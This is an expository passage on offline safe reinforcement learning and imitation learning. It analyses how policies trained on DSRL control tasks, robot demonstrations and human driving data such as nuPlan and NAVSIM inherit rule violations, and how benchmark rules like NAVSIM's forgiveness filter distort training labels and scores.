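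The limit must also be achievable. Chittepu and colleagues assume that at least one policy has an expected cost strictly below the limit. *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) makes the corresponding assumption for several constraints, each with its own multiplier. Both papers also restrict the policy to what the original model could produce. If no recorded driver ever stopped at a stop sign, no such policy can meet a 1% limit on rolling, however high the multiplier. A check applied while the policy is in use can also run out of permitted actions. In the earlier example, the check must start braking 19 meters before the line, and if it waits until 5 meters, every available action breaks the rule.

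Rules that conflict in ordinary traffic are harder to handle. A car behind a parked truck can't obey both a rule against crossing the center line and a rule against blocking the road. Assigning each rule a numerical penalty would let minor gains offset a serious violation. A strict ranking avoids this because a lower rule counts only when the available actions are equally good under the higher ones. Applied literally, however, a ranking with collisions at the top would never let the car move, because every movement carries some risk of a collision. In a workable version, someone must first set an acceptable level of collision risk, and the car then chooses the action within that level that best respects the center line.

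## Experiments in simulated control and robot manipulation

The stop-sign calculations assume unlimited data and a policy that fits it exactly. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compared the remedies using limited data and ordinary neural networks. Researchers were still using the paper's benchmark, DSRL, in 2026 to compare methods, many of which are newer than the benchmark.

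### The DSRL benchmark

DSRL has 38 simulated tasks, all with closed-loop tests. In 16, a simple robot has to reach goals, press buttons, push a box or drive in circles without touching hazards or crossing boundaries. In five, a creature such as a two-legged walker or a swimmer has to move as fast as it can under a speed limit. In eight others, a ball, a car, a drone or a four-legged "ant" has to run or circle. The last nine are driving tasks in the MetaDrive simulator.

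The demonstrators are software agents that Liu and colleagues trained with several reinforcement learning algorithms under cost limits that they gradually raised or lowered. They pooled the agents' trajectories and removed some of those with nearly identical reward and cost, leaving more than 75,000 that range from cautious to reckless. Because of this filtering, the share of trajectories without violations reflects a design choice, not how often any real demonstrator breaks a rule.

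A reward score of 0 corresponds to the lowest return on record for a task, and 1 to the highest. The cost score is the policy's average cost divided by the limit, so a score above 1 means the policy exceeds the limit. Liu and colleagues tested each method under three limits (20, 40 and 80 in the Safety Gymnasium tasks, and 10, 20 and 40 elsewhere) and averaged the scores. A policy within the limit can still commit many violations; for example, at a limit of 40, a score of 0.5 means a cost of 20 per episode.

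| Method | Remedy | Safety Gymnasium (21 tasks) | Bullet Safety Gym (8 tasks) | MetaDrive (9 tasks) | Tasks within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC-All | none | 0.46 / 3.03 | 0.64 / 3.36 | 0.42 / 2.06 | 7 |
| BC-Safe | filtering | 0.34 / 0.75 | 0.52 / 0.82 | 0.18 / 0.58 | 31 |
| COptiDICE | reweighting | 0.37 / 2.65 | 0.55 / 2.55 | 0.58 / 2.77 | 8 |
| Constrained Decision Transformer | cost conditioning | 0.54 / 1.06 | 0.68 / 1.04 | 0.42 / 0.80 | 21 |
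| BCQ-Lag | penalty in training | 0.50 / 3.29 | 0.74 / 3.11 | 0.54 / 2.05 | 8 |
| BEAR-Lag | penalty in training | 0.39 / 2.70 | 0.48 / 3.80 | 0.02 / 0.39 | 14 |
| CPQ | penalty in training | 0.27 / 2.79 | 0.33 / 1.12 | −0.06 / 0.06 | 20 |

Each pair gives average reward, then average cost. BC-All, trained by plain behavior cloning on the whole dataset, exceeded the cost limit on 31 of the 38 tasks.

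Most of those violations look inherited. BC-All takes no limit as input, so its raw cost should be about the same under all three limits, and we can estimate it from its score. On the ant's speed task, a score of 3.72 implies a cost of about 128 per episode. *OSIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2026) lists the average cost of the DSRL recordings for six tasks, excluding low-reward recordings, and for the ant it is 122. BC-All's cost is also close to that of the recordings on the walker's speed task (133 and 125), a circling task (143 and 130) and a goal-reaching task (33 and 39). The two differ more for the swimmer (162 and 110) and a button-pressing task (36 and 85). The comparison is rough, because BC-All also learned from the low-reward recordings. Still, on four of the six tasks, its cost is about what we would expect if it copied the recordings faithfully.

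### What filtering gained and lost

BC-Safe clones only the trajectories that stay within the limit. It stayed within the limit on 31 tasks, more than any other method in the comparison, but it earned less reward than BC-All, by about a quarter in Safety Gymnasium, a fifth in Bullet Safety Gym and more than half in MetaDrive. Liu and colleagues write in their appendix that BC-Safe stays below the limit "across all tasks", but in their results it exceeded the limit on seven, though only slightly on three of them.

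BC-Safe can't have inherited the excess on those seven tasks, because every trajectory it learned from obeyed the limit and an exact copy would too, on average. The oddest case is a MetaDrive task named hardsparse, where filtering lowered reward from 0.42 to 0.17 and raised cost from 1.80 to 3.25. Perhaps the car drove badly because it had less data to learn from, and this led to more violations. But filtering worked well on the two most similar tasks, with costs of 0.40 and 0.22, so one bad training run could also explain the result.

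### Conditioning and the role of luck

The Constrained Decision Transformer predicts each action from the recent history, a requested reward and a requested cost. It earned more reward than BC-Safe on 35 of the 38 tasks but exceeded the cost limit on 17. It earned more while staying within the limit on only 18, so the results only partly support Liu and colleagues' conclusion that it generally earns more "while maintaining safety". Most of the breaches were moderate, with a cost below 1.8 on all but two tasks.

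The transformer exceeded the limit on all eight goal and button tasks, where the positions of the goals and hazards vary at random. It stayed within the limit on all five speed tasks, where the policy largely determines whether the agent goes too fast. Theory would lead us to expect this pattern, and Liu and colleagues also attribute the transformer's failures to randomness.

### Why the optimizing methods did badly

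COptiDICE, the reweighting method that considers where each action leads, stayed within the cost limit on only eight tasks. In MetaDrive, it had a higher cost than plain cloning. These results don't rule out reweighting in general, because COptiDICE also tries to maximize reward. The benchmark doesn't include the simplest version, which clones the demonstrations but gives high-cost ones less weight.

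BCQ-Lag and BEAR-Lag estimate the future reward and cost of each action, then subtract a multiple of the cost from the reward. The multiplier rises while the estimated cost is above the limit. CPQ also treats actions missing from the data as costly. All three methods had very uneven results, probably because of errors in the cost estimates. CPQ had a cost of 12.51 on one button task, but in MetaDrive it earned less reward than the worst recorded trajectory, so it behaved much like a car that never drives. CPQ stayed within the cost limit on 20 tasks, and nine of them were these MetaDrive tasks. DSRL includes no method that blocks actions during use, so it does not test that form of explicit constraint.

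Two tasks show how much the results depend on the problem. In the first, a simulated cheetah has to run fast without exceeding a speed limit. Costs are given as multiples of the permitted cost. Plain cloning earned a reward of 0.97 at a cost of 13.1. Filtering cut the cost to 0.54 and kept a reward of 0.88, while the transformer did better on both, with a reward of 1.00 and a cost of 0.01. BCQ-Lag earned the highest reward, 1.05, but its cost was 18.21.

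In the second task, CarCircle2, a car earns more reward the closer it circles to a boundary it must not cross. Every method exceeded the cost limit. Filtering cut the cost from 6.44 to 3.38, the transformer had the lowest cost at 2.53, and COptiDICE had the highest at 7.99. In the almost identical Bullet Safety Gym version of the task, filtering had a cost of only 0.84 and the transformer 0.95. Liu and colleagues suspect that task length explains the difference, because Safety Gymnasium episodes have more steps, each of them shorter. Longer episodes give a policy more chances to drift and make recordings without any violations rarer.

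### How the data set the difficulty

The content of the recordings also matters. In their paper on the Constrained Decision Transformer, Liu and colleagues compare the best reward among the trajectories within the limit with the best reward among those at or above it:

$$\varepsilon = \max_{C(\tau)\le\kappa} R(\tau)\;-\;\max_{C(\tau)\ge\kappa} R(\tau)$$

where $\kappa$ is the limit and $R$ and $C$ are a trajectory's total reward and cost. If $\varepsilon$ is positive, the best recording also obeys the rule, and an algorithm that pursues reward alone may end up compliant. If it is negative, breaking the rule pays. They found that ordinary algorithms without any cost term could stay within the limit when $\varepsilon$ was large, and did worse as it shrank. The number allows comparisons only between datasets for the same task, and lucky recordings can inflate it.

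Liu and colleagues tested the same idea in the benchmark paper by removing data. When they discarded the higher-reward half of the low-cost trajectories, violations looked more rewarding in the remaining data, and the policies in Bullet Safety Gym earned higher rewards and incurred higher costs. Discarding the higher-reward half of the high-cost trajectories tended to lower costs instead. A company that collects demonstrations only from its fastest workers might unintentionally create the first kind of dataset.

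They also simulated a faulty checker by relabeling 1%, 5% or 10% of the high-cost trajectories as low-cost and high-reward. Several methods got worse, and in Safety Gymnasium, CPQ's reward fell sharply while its cost rose. This is a harsher test than random error because the false labels made the worst trajectories look like the best.

### Combining the filter with conditioning

Su, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, argue that cost conditioning wastes good data. A policy asked for a cost of 10 learns mostly from trajectories that cost about 10, although trajectories that cost 2 or 5 are just as acceptable. Their method, B2R, first filters out every trajectory above the limit. It then adds a constant to the cost labels of each remaining trajectory so that they all start at the limit:

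$$\hat C'_t = \hat C_t + (\kappa - C(\tau))$$

Here $\hat C_t$ is the cost still to come at step $t$. If the limit is 10 and a trajectory has a total cost of 4, its labels originally count down from 4 to 0. B2R changes them to count down from 10 to 6 but leaves the recorded actions unchanged. When the policy is deployed, the operator always requests a cost equal to the limit, and the policy can use everything it learned from the compliant data.

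B2R stayed within the cost limit on 35 of the 38 tasks. It recovered most of the reward that BC-Safe had lost in Bullet Safety Gym and Safety Gymnasium. In MetaDrive, its reward was 0.72, against 0.18 for BC-Safe, at nearly the same cost. Some of the gain may come from its larger network and its use of reward labels, which BC-Safe lacks. But Su and colleagues tested parts of the method by removing them one at a time on nine tasks. Removing the filter raised costs markedly and made them vary more between training runs. When the shifted labels were removed, the policy often exceeded the limit while earning the same reward.

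So filtering and conditioning work better together than either does alone. The filter removes the violations, and conditioning on reward helps the policy imitate the more skillful remaining trajectories. The three tasks where B2R failed, including CarCircle2, were all circling tasks. Su and colleagues say the high-reward recordings in these tasks are also the high-cost ones, so the data contain too few examples of precise driving near the boundary.

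The count of 35 is somewhat generous because it relies on averages over three limits. On the MetaDrive task easysparse, B2R counts as compliant because its average cost is 0.70. In a separate test, its costs were 0.26, 1.08 and 0.81 at limits of 10, 20 and 40, so the policy broke the middle limit. The 1.08 would matter more than the average to an engineer who needed a limit of 20.

### Scores that changed on a second run

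Su and colleagues take most of their rival scores from the 2023 benchmark. When they reran the Constrained Decision Transformer, one result changed a great deal. On the MetaDrive task mediummean, its cost rose from 0.75 in the benchmark, which is within the limit, to 1.92 in the new run, nearly twice the limit. Its reward rose from 0.45 to 0.81.

Su and colleagues tried leaving a safety margin on four tasks by requesting a cost below the limit. On a circling task, requesting 70% of the limit lowered the transformer's cost from 0.90 to 0.61 and barely affected the reward. On the mediummean task, the same request lowered the cost only from 1.92 to 1.85. Lowering the request won't make a policy safe if the policy doesn't reliably follow requests.

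Guo, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization*, tested the older methods on four speed tasks at a limit of 10, half the strictest limit in the original benchmark for those tasks. The transformer, which had passed all four tasks in 2023, broke the limit on all of them, with costs from 1.12 to 6.04 times the limit.

The stricter limit can't fully explain the difference. On the cheetah task, the benchmark score of 0.01 implies a raw cost of at most about 4 per episode, while Guo and colleagues' score of 3.65 implies about 37. A stricter limit should not make a policy commit more violations. Guo and colleagues used untuned default settings, so the method may be sensitive to its settings or may handle low cost limits badly. CPQ's score rose even more on this task, from 0.74 to 14.7. Given differences this large, a small lead in published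 scores is weak evidence that one method is better than another.

Guo and colleagues' own method, DRCORL, stayed within the limit on all four tasks, with rewards from 0.68 to 0.88. It first trains a copy of the demonstrators, then improves on it while penalizing large departures from the copy. When a change that would raise the reward would also raise the cost, the method removes the conflicting part. It also uses a deliberately high estimate of cost, based on how much several estimators disagree. Penalty methods can therefore work without new data, at least when the rule is a simple speed limit, although four tasks are a much smaller test than 38.

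### How much clean data a filter needs

The stop-sign filter left 100 clean approaches out of 1,000. To test the effect of such data loss, Su and colleagues trained B2R on random samples of the compliant trajectories at a limit of 10.

| Share of the clean data | BallCircle | DroneCircle | easysparse | mediummean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.59 / 2.50 | 0.37 / 2.37 | 0.60 / 0.27 | 0.35 / 0.33 |
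| 20% | 0.61 / 0.88 | 0.44 / 0.78 | 0.66 / 0.63 | 0.43 / 2.57 |
| 50% | 0.64 / 0.80 | 0.53 / 0.26 | 0.59 / 0.00 | 0.42 / 0.09 |
| 100% | 0.67 / 0.59 | 0.57 / 0.34 | 0.63 / 0.26 | 0.75 / 0.06 |

The pairs again give reward, then cost. Su and colleagues describe the decline as graceful, which is fair for the two circling tasks down to 20% of the data. At 5%, both policies' costs were well over twice the limit, although every trajectory they had learned from was within it. These violations came from poor skill rather than imitation, and stricter filtering would only add to them. On mediummean, the policy failed with 20% of the data but not with 5%, so chance clearly affects these figures too.

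Each additional deletion can remove inherited violations and add new ones. In these tests, the new violations became serious somewhere between a fifth and a twentieth of the clean data, but the threshold could be very different for another task.

### Learning from recordings marked as bad

All the methods so far need a cost for every step or trajectory, which is often unavailable. A taxi company may have a folder of dashcam clips of driving that led to complaints and a much larger archive that nobody has checked. Can a policy learn from the archive while avoiding whatever the complaint clips have in common?

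SafeDICE, which Jang and colleagues published in 2023, treats the archive as a mixture. As Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran (2025), in *SafeMIL*, describe it, the method trains a discriminator to tell the marked recordings from the archive and uses its output to calculate the weights. Let $\alpha$ be the share of the archive that resembles the marked recordings. If $p_U$, $p_N$ and $p_P$ are the frequencies of an action in the archive, the marked recordings and the good part of the archive, then

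$$p_U=\alpha\,p_N+(1-\alpha)\,p_P$$

and the weight that turns the archive into its good part is

$$\frac{p_P}{p_U}=\frac{1-\alpha\,p_N/p_U}{1-\alpha}$$

Suppose that every marked recording at the stop sign is a roll, as is 90% of the archive. With $\alpha=0.9$, a roll gets a weight of 0, so the policy always stops. With $\alpha=0.5$, a roll gets 0.89 and a stop gets 2, and the policy still rolls 80% of the time. The method therefore depends on a good value for $\alpha$, which an unchecked archive doesn't provide. Like COptiDICE, SafeDICE also accounts for the situations that each action leads to.

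SafeMIL learns a cost function instead. It draws a group of short clips from the marked recordings and another from the archive, then adjusts the function until the marked group has the higher total cost. The groups are large because a single archive clip may be just as bad as a marked one. If only 5% of the archive is good, a random group of 128 clips still contains at least one good clip 99.9% of the time. The learned cost function then serves as the checker in ordinary reweighting. SafeMIL gives each archive trajectory a weight of $e^{-\hat c/\beta}$, where $\hat c$ is its learned cost, and clones the weighted data.

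Burnwal and colleagues prove that, if all bad clips have similar costs, the marked group has the higher total whenever the archive group contains a good clip. That assumption matters a lot because one good clip in 128 lowers the group's average by less than 1%, which ordinary differences between bad clips could easily outweigh. In practice, the method needs an archive that is better on average and enough groups for the difference to show.

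The SafeMIL experiments used six DSRL tasks, with 50 marked trajectories and an archive of 200. The table gives each policy's cost minus that of a reference policy trained with COptiDICE on the true rewards and costs. T-REX-WBC, another reweighting method, learns a score that ranks archive trajectories above marked ones.

| Task | Plain cloning | SafeDICE | T-REX-WBC | SafeMIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
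| Walker speed | 14.7 | 6.9 | 9.3 | 1.2 |
| Swimmer speed | 89.8 | 142.6 | 60.4 | 10.2 |
| Ant speed | 38.5 | 41.0 | 25.7 | 0.9 |
| Point-Circle2 | 83.4 | 65.4 | 4.8 | 39.2 |
| Point-Goal1 | 10.3 | 11.1 | 11.0 | 5.6 |
| Point-Button1 | −10.7 | −11.1 | −15.1 | −10.3 |

SafeMIL clearly reduced inherited violations on the three speed tasks while keeping its reward within about 5% of plain cloning's. On Point-Goal1, it cut the excess cost by almost half but lost about 14% of the reward. It did much worse than T-REX-WBC on Point-Circle2 and no better than plain cloning on Point-Button1. SafeDICE had a higher cost than plain cloning on three of the six tasks, although some of those differences are within the margin of error.

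Burnwal and colleagues report that SafeMIL is 3.7 times better than the best rival in the median task. That number is the midpoint between the ratios on two tasks, 1.86 and 5.54. The ratios mean little because they compare excess costs, the amounts by which each method's cost exceeds a reference policy's. On the ant task, SafeMIL's excess cost is 0.9 and the best rival's is 25.7, a ratio of about 30. If the reference policy had a cost of 20, the actual costs would be 20.9 and 45.7, a ratio of about 2.

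The reference may itself violate often, so a score near zero means that a policy violates about as often as the reference does. On Point-Button1, all the methods, including plain cloning, had a lower cost than the reference. In the original benchmark, COptiDICE exceeded the limit on five of these six tasks, although it learned from different data there.

The average also does not show how bad the worst runs were. On Point-Circle2, the fifth of SafeMIL's runs with the highest cost exceeded the reference by 107 on average, compared with 39 for all its runs. On Point-Button1, the highest-cost fifth exceeded the reference by an average of 97 for SafeMIL and 85 for plain cloning.

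### Bad examples that cover too little

The archive in the SafeMIL test separated good and bad behavior more sharply than real human data would, since human violations range from a car creeping over the line to one that never brakes. It combined trajectories from the quarter of the data with the lowest safety costs and the quarter with the highest, and left out everything in between. On the walker task, the bad trajectories had 27 times the safety cost of the good ones.

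In *OSIL*, Burnwal and colleagues include trajectories of intermediate cost. Their archive holds every trajectory that earned more than half of the top reward, whatever its cost, and the 50 marked examples come from the 30% with the highest cost. On this data, SafeDICE did about as well as plain cloning on most tasks. Burnwal and colleagues attribute this to SafeDICE's assumption that the archive contains only good behavior and behavior like the marked examples.

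OSIL learns a cost function by ranking marked clips above archive clips, and also trains it to treat neighboring moments in a trajectory as similar. It then estimates how much cost will follow from each action and trains the policy to minimize

$$-\log\pi(a\mid x)+\alpha\,Q(x_0,\pi(x_0))$$

The first term is the cloning loss. In the second, $Q$ is the predicted cost of the whole episode from the starting situation $x_0$, and $\alpha$ is now a penalty weight that rises when the policy chooses higher-cost actions than the demonstrators did. Because $Q$ covers the whole episode, OSIL can discourage an early action that leads to a later violation. The formula that OSIL minimizes contains no cost limit, although Burnwal and colleagues present the method as learning under one. An operator can make the policy more or less cautious but can't request a particular violation rate.

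Averaged over the same six tasks, OSIL's cost score was almost 2.8 times better than the best rival's, this time relative to the Constrained Decision Transformer as the reference policy. OSIL's policies came close to the reference in cost while keeping a high reward. Replacing the learned cost with the true one hardly changed the results on the speed tasks but gave a better policy on Point-Circle2. On the goal and button tasks, the learned cost made the policy too cautious, which lowered its reward.

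On Point-Circle2, Burnwal and colleagues then cut the number of marked examples from 50 to 20, 10 and 5. The policy got gradually worse but still beat the rival methods. Shrinking the archive also made it worse. OSIL seems to tolerate a few labelling mistakes, since it still beat its rivals when random trajectories from the archive replaced a fifth of the marked ones. Its results got worse, however, as the share of mistaken marks grew from 10% to 50%.

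Poor coverage was much more damaging. In another test, the marked trajectories had high costs but low rewards, while most of the archive earned high rewards. None of the methods learned a safe policy on either task. The policies kept imitating high-reward behavior, including violations, because the marked examples hardly resembled it. Similarly, marking clumsy crashes would do little to stop the taxi company's policy from copying drivers who run red lights smoothly.

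### Robot manipulation and human operators

DSRL barely covers manipulation. Its nearest equivalent is four tasks in which a robot pushes a box. Plain cloning stayed within the cost limit on these tasks, with costs between 0.36 and 0.91, apparently because the recordings contained few violations to inherit. High rewards were harder to achieve, and no method in the original comparison earned more than 0.33.

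Many robot arms learn from teleoperation, in which a person controls the arm remotely and software records the movements. A natural way to filter these recordings is to keep those that complete the task, but a successful recording can still break a rule. Suppose an operator has to put a cup on a shelf and takes a shortcut through the space where a coworker usually stands. The cup reaches the shelf, so the filter keeps the recording. If the shortcut also succeeds more often than the permitted route, filtering will make it more common in the data, just as a request for fast crossings made rolling stops more common. To detect this, a study that measures success before and after filtering would also have to count entries into the forbidden space.

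Some rules for robot arms are easy to check, such as limits on speed, force or distance from a person. Others, such as handling a patient gently, may need human judgment, and methods that learn from marked examples look more promising for these. But in their experiments, Burnwal and colleagues used the simulator's exact cost count in place of human judgment to select the marked trajectories, then hid that count from the learner. A tired supervisor reviewing video would miss violations that happen out of view and might mark an awkward movement that broke no rule.

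DSRL has two other advantages over human data. Liu and colleagues trained some of their demonstrators to obey strict limits, so the recordings include skilled agents that also follow the rules. They also made the agents act somewhat randomly to get varied data, and a clone can average out random slips but not shared habits. Human demonstrations may lack either advantage. If every operator takes the same shortcut past the coworker, the filter has no compliant movement to keep.

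## How often recorded human drivers break rules, and how planners copy them

The demonstrators in DSRL were software agents, so its creators could decide how many violations went into the data. Driving planners learn from recordings of people, and nobody chose how many violations those recordings contain. Researchers have counted some of these violations, but the counts depend heavily on the criteria a program uses to detect them.

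### Speeding in nuPlan

nuPlan contains more than 1,300 hours of driving from four cities. Besides the speeding in over 10% of its training scenes, Tang and colleagues found some uncomfortable maneuvers and some moments when the car came very close to a collision. Because the speeding figure counts scenes, it gives no idea of how far over the limit the drivers went, or for how long.

Tang and colleagues tested three planners in a closed-loop simulation of a scene in which the human driver had exceeded the speed limit on part of the route. PLUTO and Diffusion Planner, which had learned only from demonstrations, copied the driver's speeding. The third planner, which the team had trained further with rewards for obeying rules, kept to the limit.

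We would expect this if the planners inherited the drivers' speeding, but a single scene chosen to illustrate a point can't show how much of it planners inherit.

### Counting violations with formal rules

Some researchers count violations by translating traffic law into formal logic, so that each rule specifies when it applies and what must then hold. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) applies such rules to public recordings of German and Chinese traffic. About 1% of vehicles in the German recordings and more than 2% in the Chinese ones broke the zipper-merge rule, which requires cars to take turns where a lane ends. Drivers in the Chinese recordings were also much more likely to overtake without a clear speed advantage.

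These figures can't be compared directly with the speeding figure, because they count vehicles instead of scenes. Violation rates also depend on the period they cover. For some rules, the paper gives two rates, one over the whole recording and one over only the time when the rule applied. Its rule on safe lane changes applies only at the instant of the change, so the violation rate over the whole recording is close to zero. Similarly, if some nuPlan scenes show drivers who couldn't have sped because they were stuck in traffic, the speeding rate among drivers with a clear road must be higher than the rate over all scenes.

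Formal rules also need numbers that the law may not provide, such as how close counts as "near". The paper uses 5 meters for the zipper merge and 3 meters for a rule about being overtaken. According to the paper, a violation rate close to 100% would probably mean that the formal rule was wrong. A rate of 10% is harder to interpret, because it could come from a badly written rule or from drivers breaking a good one.

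People also disagree about what such counts imply. *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior* (2022) reports that road users often exceeded the speed limit, but broke the safe-distance rule more often and more severely. It concludes that self-driving cars should use knowledge of human behavior as well as the written rules, so that they drive more flexibly and more like people. Tang and colleagues, by contrast, treat speeding as a defect that training should remove. The argument for driving like people seems stronger for merging in dense traffic, where a car that waits for the full legal gap may never get in, than for speeding on an empty road.

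### NAVSIM's forgiveness rule

Human violations also complicate the testing of planners. If the recorded driver crossed the center line to pass a parked truck, should a planner lose points for doing the same? Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, decided that it shouldn't. In their benchmark, NAVSIM v2, a planner receives camera images from a recorded scene and proposes a path for the next four seconds. A program then scores the path on nine metrics, each from 0 for a failure to 1 for a full pass. For a metric $m$, the score that counts is

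$$\text{filter}_m(\text{agent},\text{human})=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } m(\text{human})=0\\ m(\text{agent}) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

If the human driver scored zero on a metric, the planner gets full marks on it whatever it does. The overall score, called EPDMS, is

$$\text{EPDMS}=\prod_{m\in\text{penalties}}\text{filter}_m\;\times\;\frac{\sum_{m\in\text{average}}w_m\,\text{filter}_m}{\sum_{m\in\text{average}}w_m}$$

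The four penalties are for at-fault collisions, leaving the drivable area, driving in the wrong direction and running red lights. In the average, progress and time to collision each have a weight of 5, and lane keeping and two comfort measures each have a weight of 2.

Running a red light therefore normally reduces the whole score to zero, but the planner loses no points if the human driver ran the same light. A planner that stops there does no better on the traffic-light metric and could score lower overall, because progress makes up five sixteenths of the average.

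Cao and colleagues justify the rule by saying that the data may contain labeling errors and that some violations are valid maneuvers, such as briefly entering the opposite lane to get around an obstacle. They also warn that the rule could hide important failures, because "human driving is not always a gold standard for safety". *CLOVER* (2026) calls the rule "false-positive penalty filtering", which implies that the human failures are false alarms.

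Developers were still using the rule in late 2026. *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (2026) reports scores that include it. The Autoware Foundation's *epdms metrics* page, part of the documentation for an open-source driving system, gives the same formula with an exemption for one comfort measure.

### How forgiveness entered the training labels

In a test, the forgiveness rule affects the score of one proposed path per scene. It has a much larger effect on GTRS-Dense, a planner that chooses from a fixed list of 16,384 candidate paths. To create its training labels, a program checks every candidate on each metric. A neural network learns to predict these labels, and the planner then picks a path with good predicted scores. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *When an Evaluation Rule Writes Training Labels* that the labeling program also applies the forgiveness rule. Whenever the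 human driver fails a metric, the program marks all 16,384 candidates as passing that metric.

A clone trained on a driver who drifted left would learn to drift left, but the GTRS-Dense network learns to treat drifting left, drifting right and crossing three lanes all as good lane keeping.

Guo and colleagues reran the program without the rule on all 103,288 training scenes and compared the two sets of labels. The human driver failed at least one metric in 12,576 scenes (12.2%).

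| Metric | Scenes the human failed | Share of all scenes | Median number of failing candidates | Scenes where forgiveness erased a difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane keeping | 9,982 | 9.7% | 14,391 | 9,831 |
| Traffic lights | 2,156 | 2.1% | 16,380 | 1,099 |
| Driving direction | 876 | 0.8% | 16,317 | 490 |
| Time to collision | 18 | 0.02% | 16,384 | 9 |
| At-fault collision | 10 | 0.01% | 16,384 | 5 |

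Some scenes appear in more than one row. The last column counts scenes where some candidates had passed and others had failed before the rule marked them all as passing. In the remaining scenes, every candidate had failed (counting half marks as failures), so the rule didn't erase any difference between them.

The rule changed 170 million labels, only 1.4% of those used in training, but all the changes were in scenes where the human failed the metric. In those scenes, the checker misses every violation of the forgiven metric, whereas the earlier stop-sign calculations assumed a checker that misses one in ten.

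The table doesn't show how often people break these rules in ordinary driving. NAVSIM's creators say they removed scenes in which the human did badly on an older version of the score. That version covered collisions but not lane keeping or traffic lights, which helps explain why collisions are so rare in the table. They say they also removed scenes that a car could handle well by holding its speed and direction, so the remaining scenes are probably harder than average. The table also leaves out speeding, because none of the nine metrics covers it.

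### What the planner learned from forgiven labels

Guo and colleagues then tested how well the trained network could tell good lane keeping from bad. Their measure, AUC, is the probability that the network ranks a random passing candidate above a random failing one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The median AUC was 0.71 on test scenes where the human had failed lane keeping, and 0.98 on other test scenes with similar numbers of failing candidates. Hydra-MDP, another planner whose released configuration uses the same label file, scored 0.66 and 0.98.

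Even the 0.71 may reflect little of what the network learned about lane keeping. The network also predicts whether each candidate stays on the drivable area, and the forgiveness rule never changed the labels for that prediction. On the forgiven training scenes, the drivable-area prediction separated good lane keeping from bad almost as well as the lane-keeping prediction did (median 0.62 versus 0.65).

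Guo and colleagues tested whether the gap arises only because the forgiven scenes are harder to judge. They trained the released planner for 300 more steps, three times with the published labels and three times with the unforgiven ones. On the forgiven test scenes, the median reached 0.82 to 0.84 with the unforgiven labels and 0.71 to 0.72 with the published ones. So forgiveness caused at least part of the gap. The rest could come from harder scenes, or from retraining too briefly to undo what the planner had already learned from forgiven labels.

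The effect on the chosen paths was smaller. Guo and colleagues scored them with forgiveness turned off. In test scenes where the human had failed a metric, unforgiven labels raised lane keeping by 2.5 to 3.5 points out of 100, and in the other scenes by 0.3 to 0.7 points. However, successive plans became less consistent. Extended comfort, which measures this consistency, fell by 6.3 to 7.6 points in the scenes where the human had failed and by 1.6 to 2.7 points overall.

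The overall score showed no clear difference between the two sets of labels. Lane keeping and extended comfort each make up only an eighth of the weighted average. Over all test scenes, lane keeping gained about 0.9 points and extended comfort lost about 2.3, which would together lower the overall score by roughly 0.2 points. The experiment couldn't reliably detect a change that small.

Guo and colleagues also tried leaving the forgiven labels out of training, so that the network learned neither "pass" nor "fail" from them. This raised lane keeping by 0.2 to 0.3 points overall with no clear loss of consistency, but they could not establish a gain in the scenes where the human had failed. This form of filtering removes the false labels without teaching the network the correct ones, and here it achieved less than restoring the correct labels.

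All these tests used four-second paths in recorded traffic, so they can't show whether the improved lane keeping would last over a longer closed-loop drive, or whether the less consistent plans would cause problems there.

### Were the drivers at fault?

Most of the human failures concern lane keeping, where the metric is much stricter than a rule against leaving the lane. A path fails if it stays more than half a meter from the center of the planned lane for two seconds outside an intersection. In a lane 3.5 meters wide, a car 2 meters wide doesn't touch the line until its center is 0.75 meters off. Guo and colleagues measured how far the drivers strayed in the 9,831 lane-keeping scenes where forgiveness had erased a difference. In 32% of the scenes, the driver never went more than 1 meter from the center, which would put the same car at most slightly over the line in a lane of that width.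 In 9%, the driver went more than 3.5 meters away, which looks more like a lane change or a detour around an obstacle than careless drifting. The 9,982 lane-keeping failures are therefore poor evidence of misconduct, though some may well be real violations.

But a good reason for the human's path seldom justifies the other candidates. Of the failing candidates that the rule marked as passing in these scenes, 85% strayed farther from the lane center than the human did, and only 9% stayed within half a meter of the human's path. A driver who moves left around a parked truck has a good reason, but that reason doesn't justify a path that leaves the lane on the right. Excusing only the failing candidates that stay close to the human's path would fit the reasoning of Cao and colleagues better.

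Of the wrongly passed candidates, 82% had also failed at least one other check, and 66% had left the drivable area. The network could therefore still reject most of them based on the other metrics, which may be why forgiveness affected its lane-keeping predictions much more than the paths it chose.

Misconduct more plausibly explains the 2,156 traffic-light failures, because running a red light is a clear offense. Yet in 1,057 of these scenes, all 16,384 candidates failed too. The recorded light or stop line may have been wrong, or the car may have been too close to stop in time when the scene began. In the second case, the driver may still have broken the rule by failing to brake earlier, before the four seconds that NAVSIM scores. Someone would have to watch the recordings to tell these cases apart.

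With forgiveness removed altogether, every candidate path in 1,589 scenes failed at least one of the metrics that reduce the whole score to zero. The candidates in each of these scenes tie at zero, so the planner can't learn from the scores which path is least bad.

The test itself can also make a human driver appear to fail. Tang and colleagues report that recorded human drives scored 93.5 out of 100 on one standard nuPlan test when the surrounding cars followed their recorded paths, but 80.3 when those cars reacted to the test car. The human driving was identical in both cases, but a recording can't respond when other cars behave differently.

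*When Shared Rollouts Fail in Defensive Driving Evaluation* (Wei, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a more extreme case in NAVSIM. A program that drives straight ahead with no information about other road users scored 79.6, while the human drivers' paths scored 74.0. A numerical fault in the simulator had sent nearly all the paths, including the human ones, far off the road. Because the humans were marked as failing almost everywhere, the rule waived the program's penalties almost everywhere. When Wei and colleagues bypassed the faulty calculation, the program scored 13.3 and the humans 88.9.

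The human failure rate also depended on how it was calculated. On a set of 450 difficult scenes, the share in which the human left the drivable area, drove in the wrong direction or failed lane keeping was 100% with the fault, compared with 0%, 9.1% and 12.9% with three stable versions of the software.

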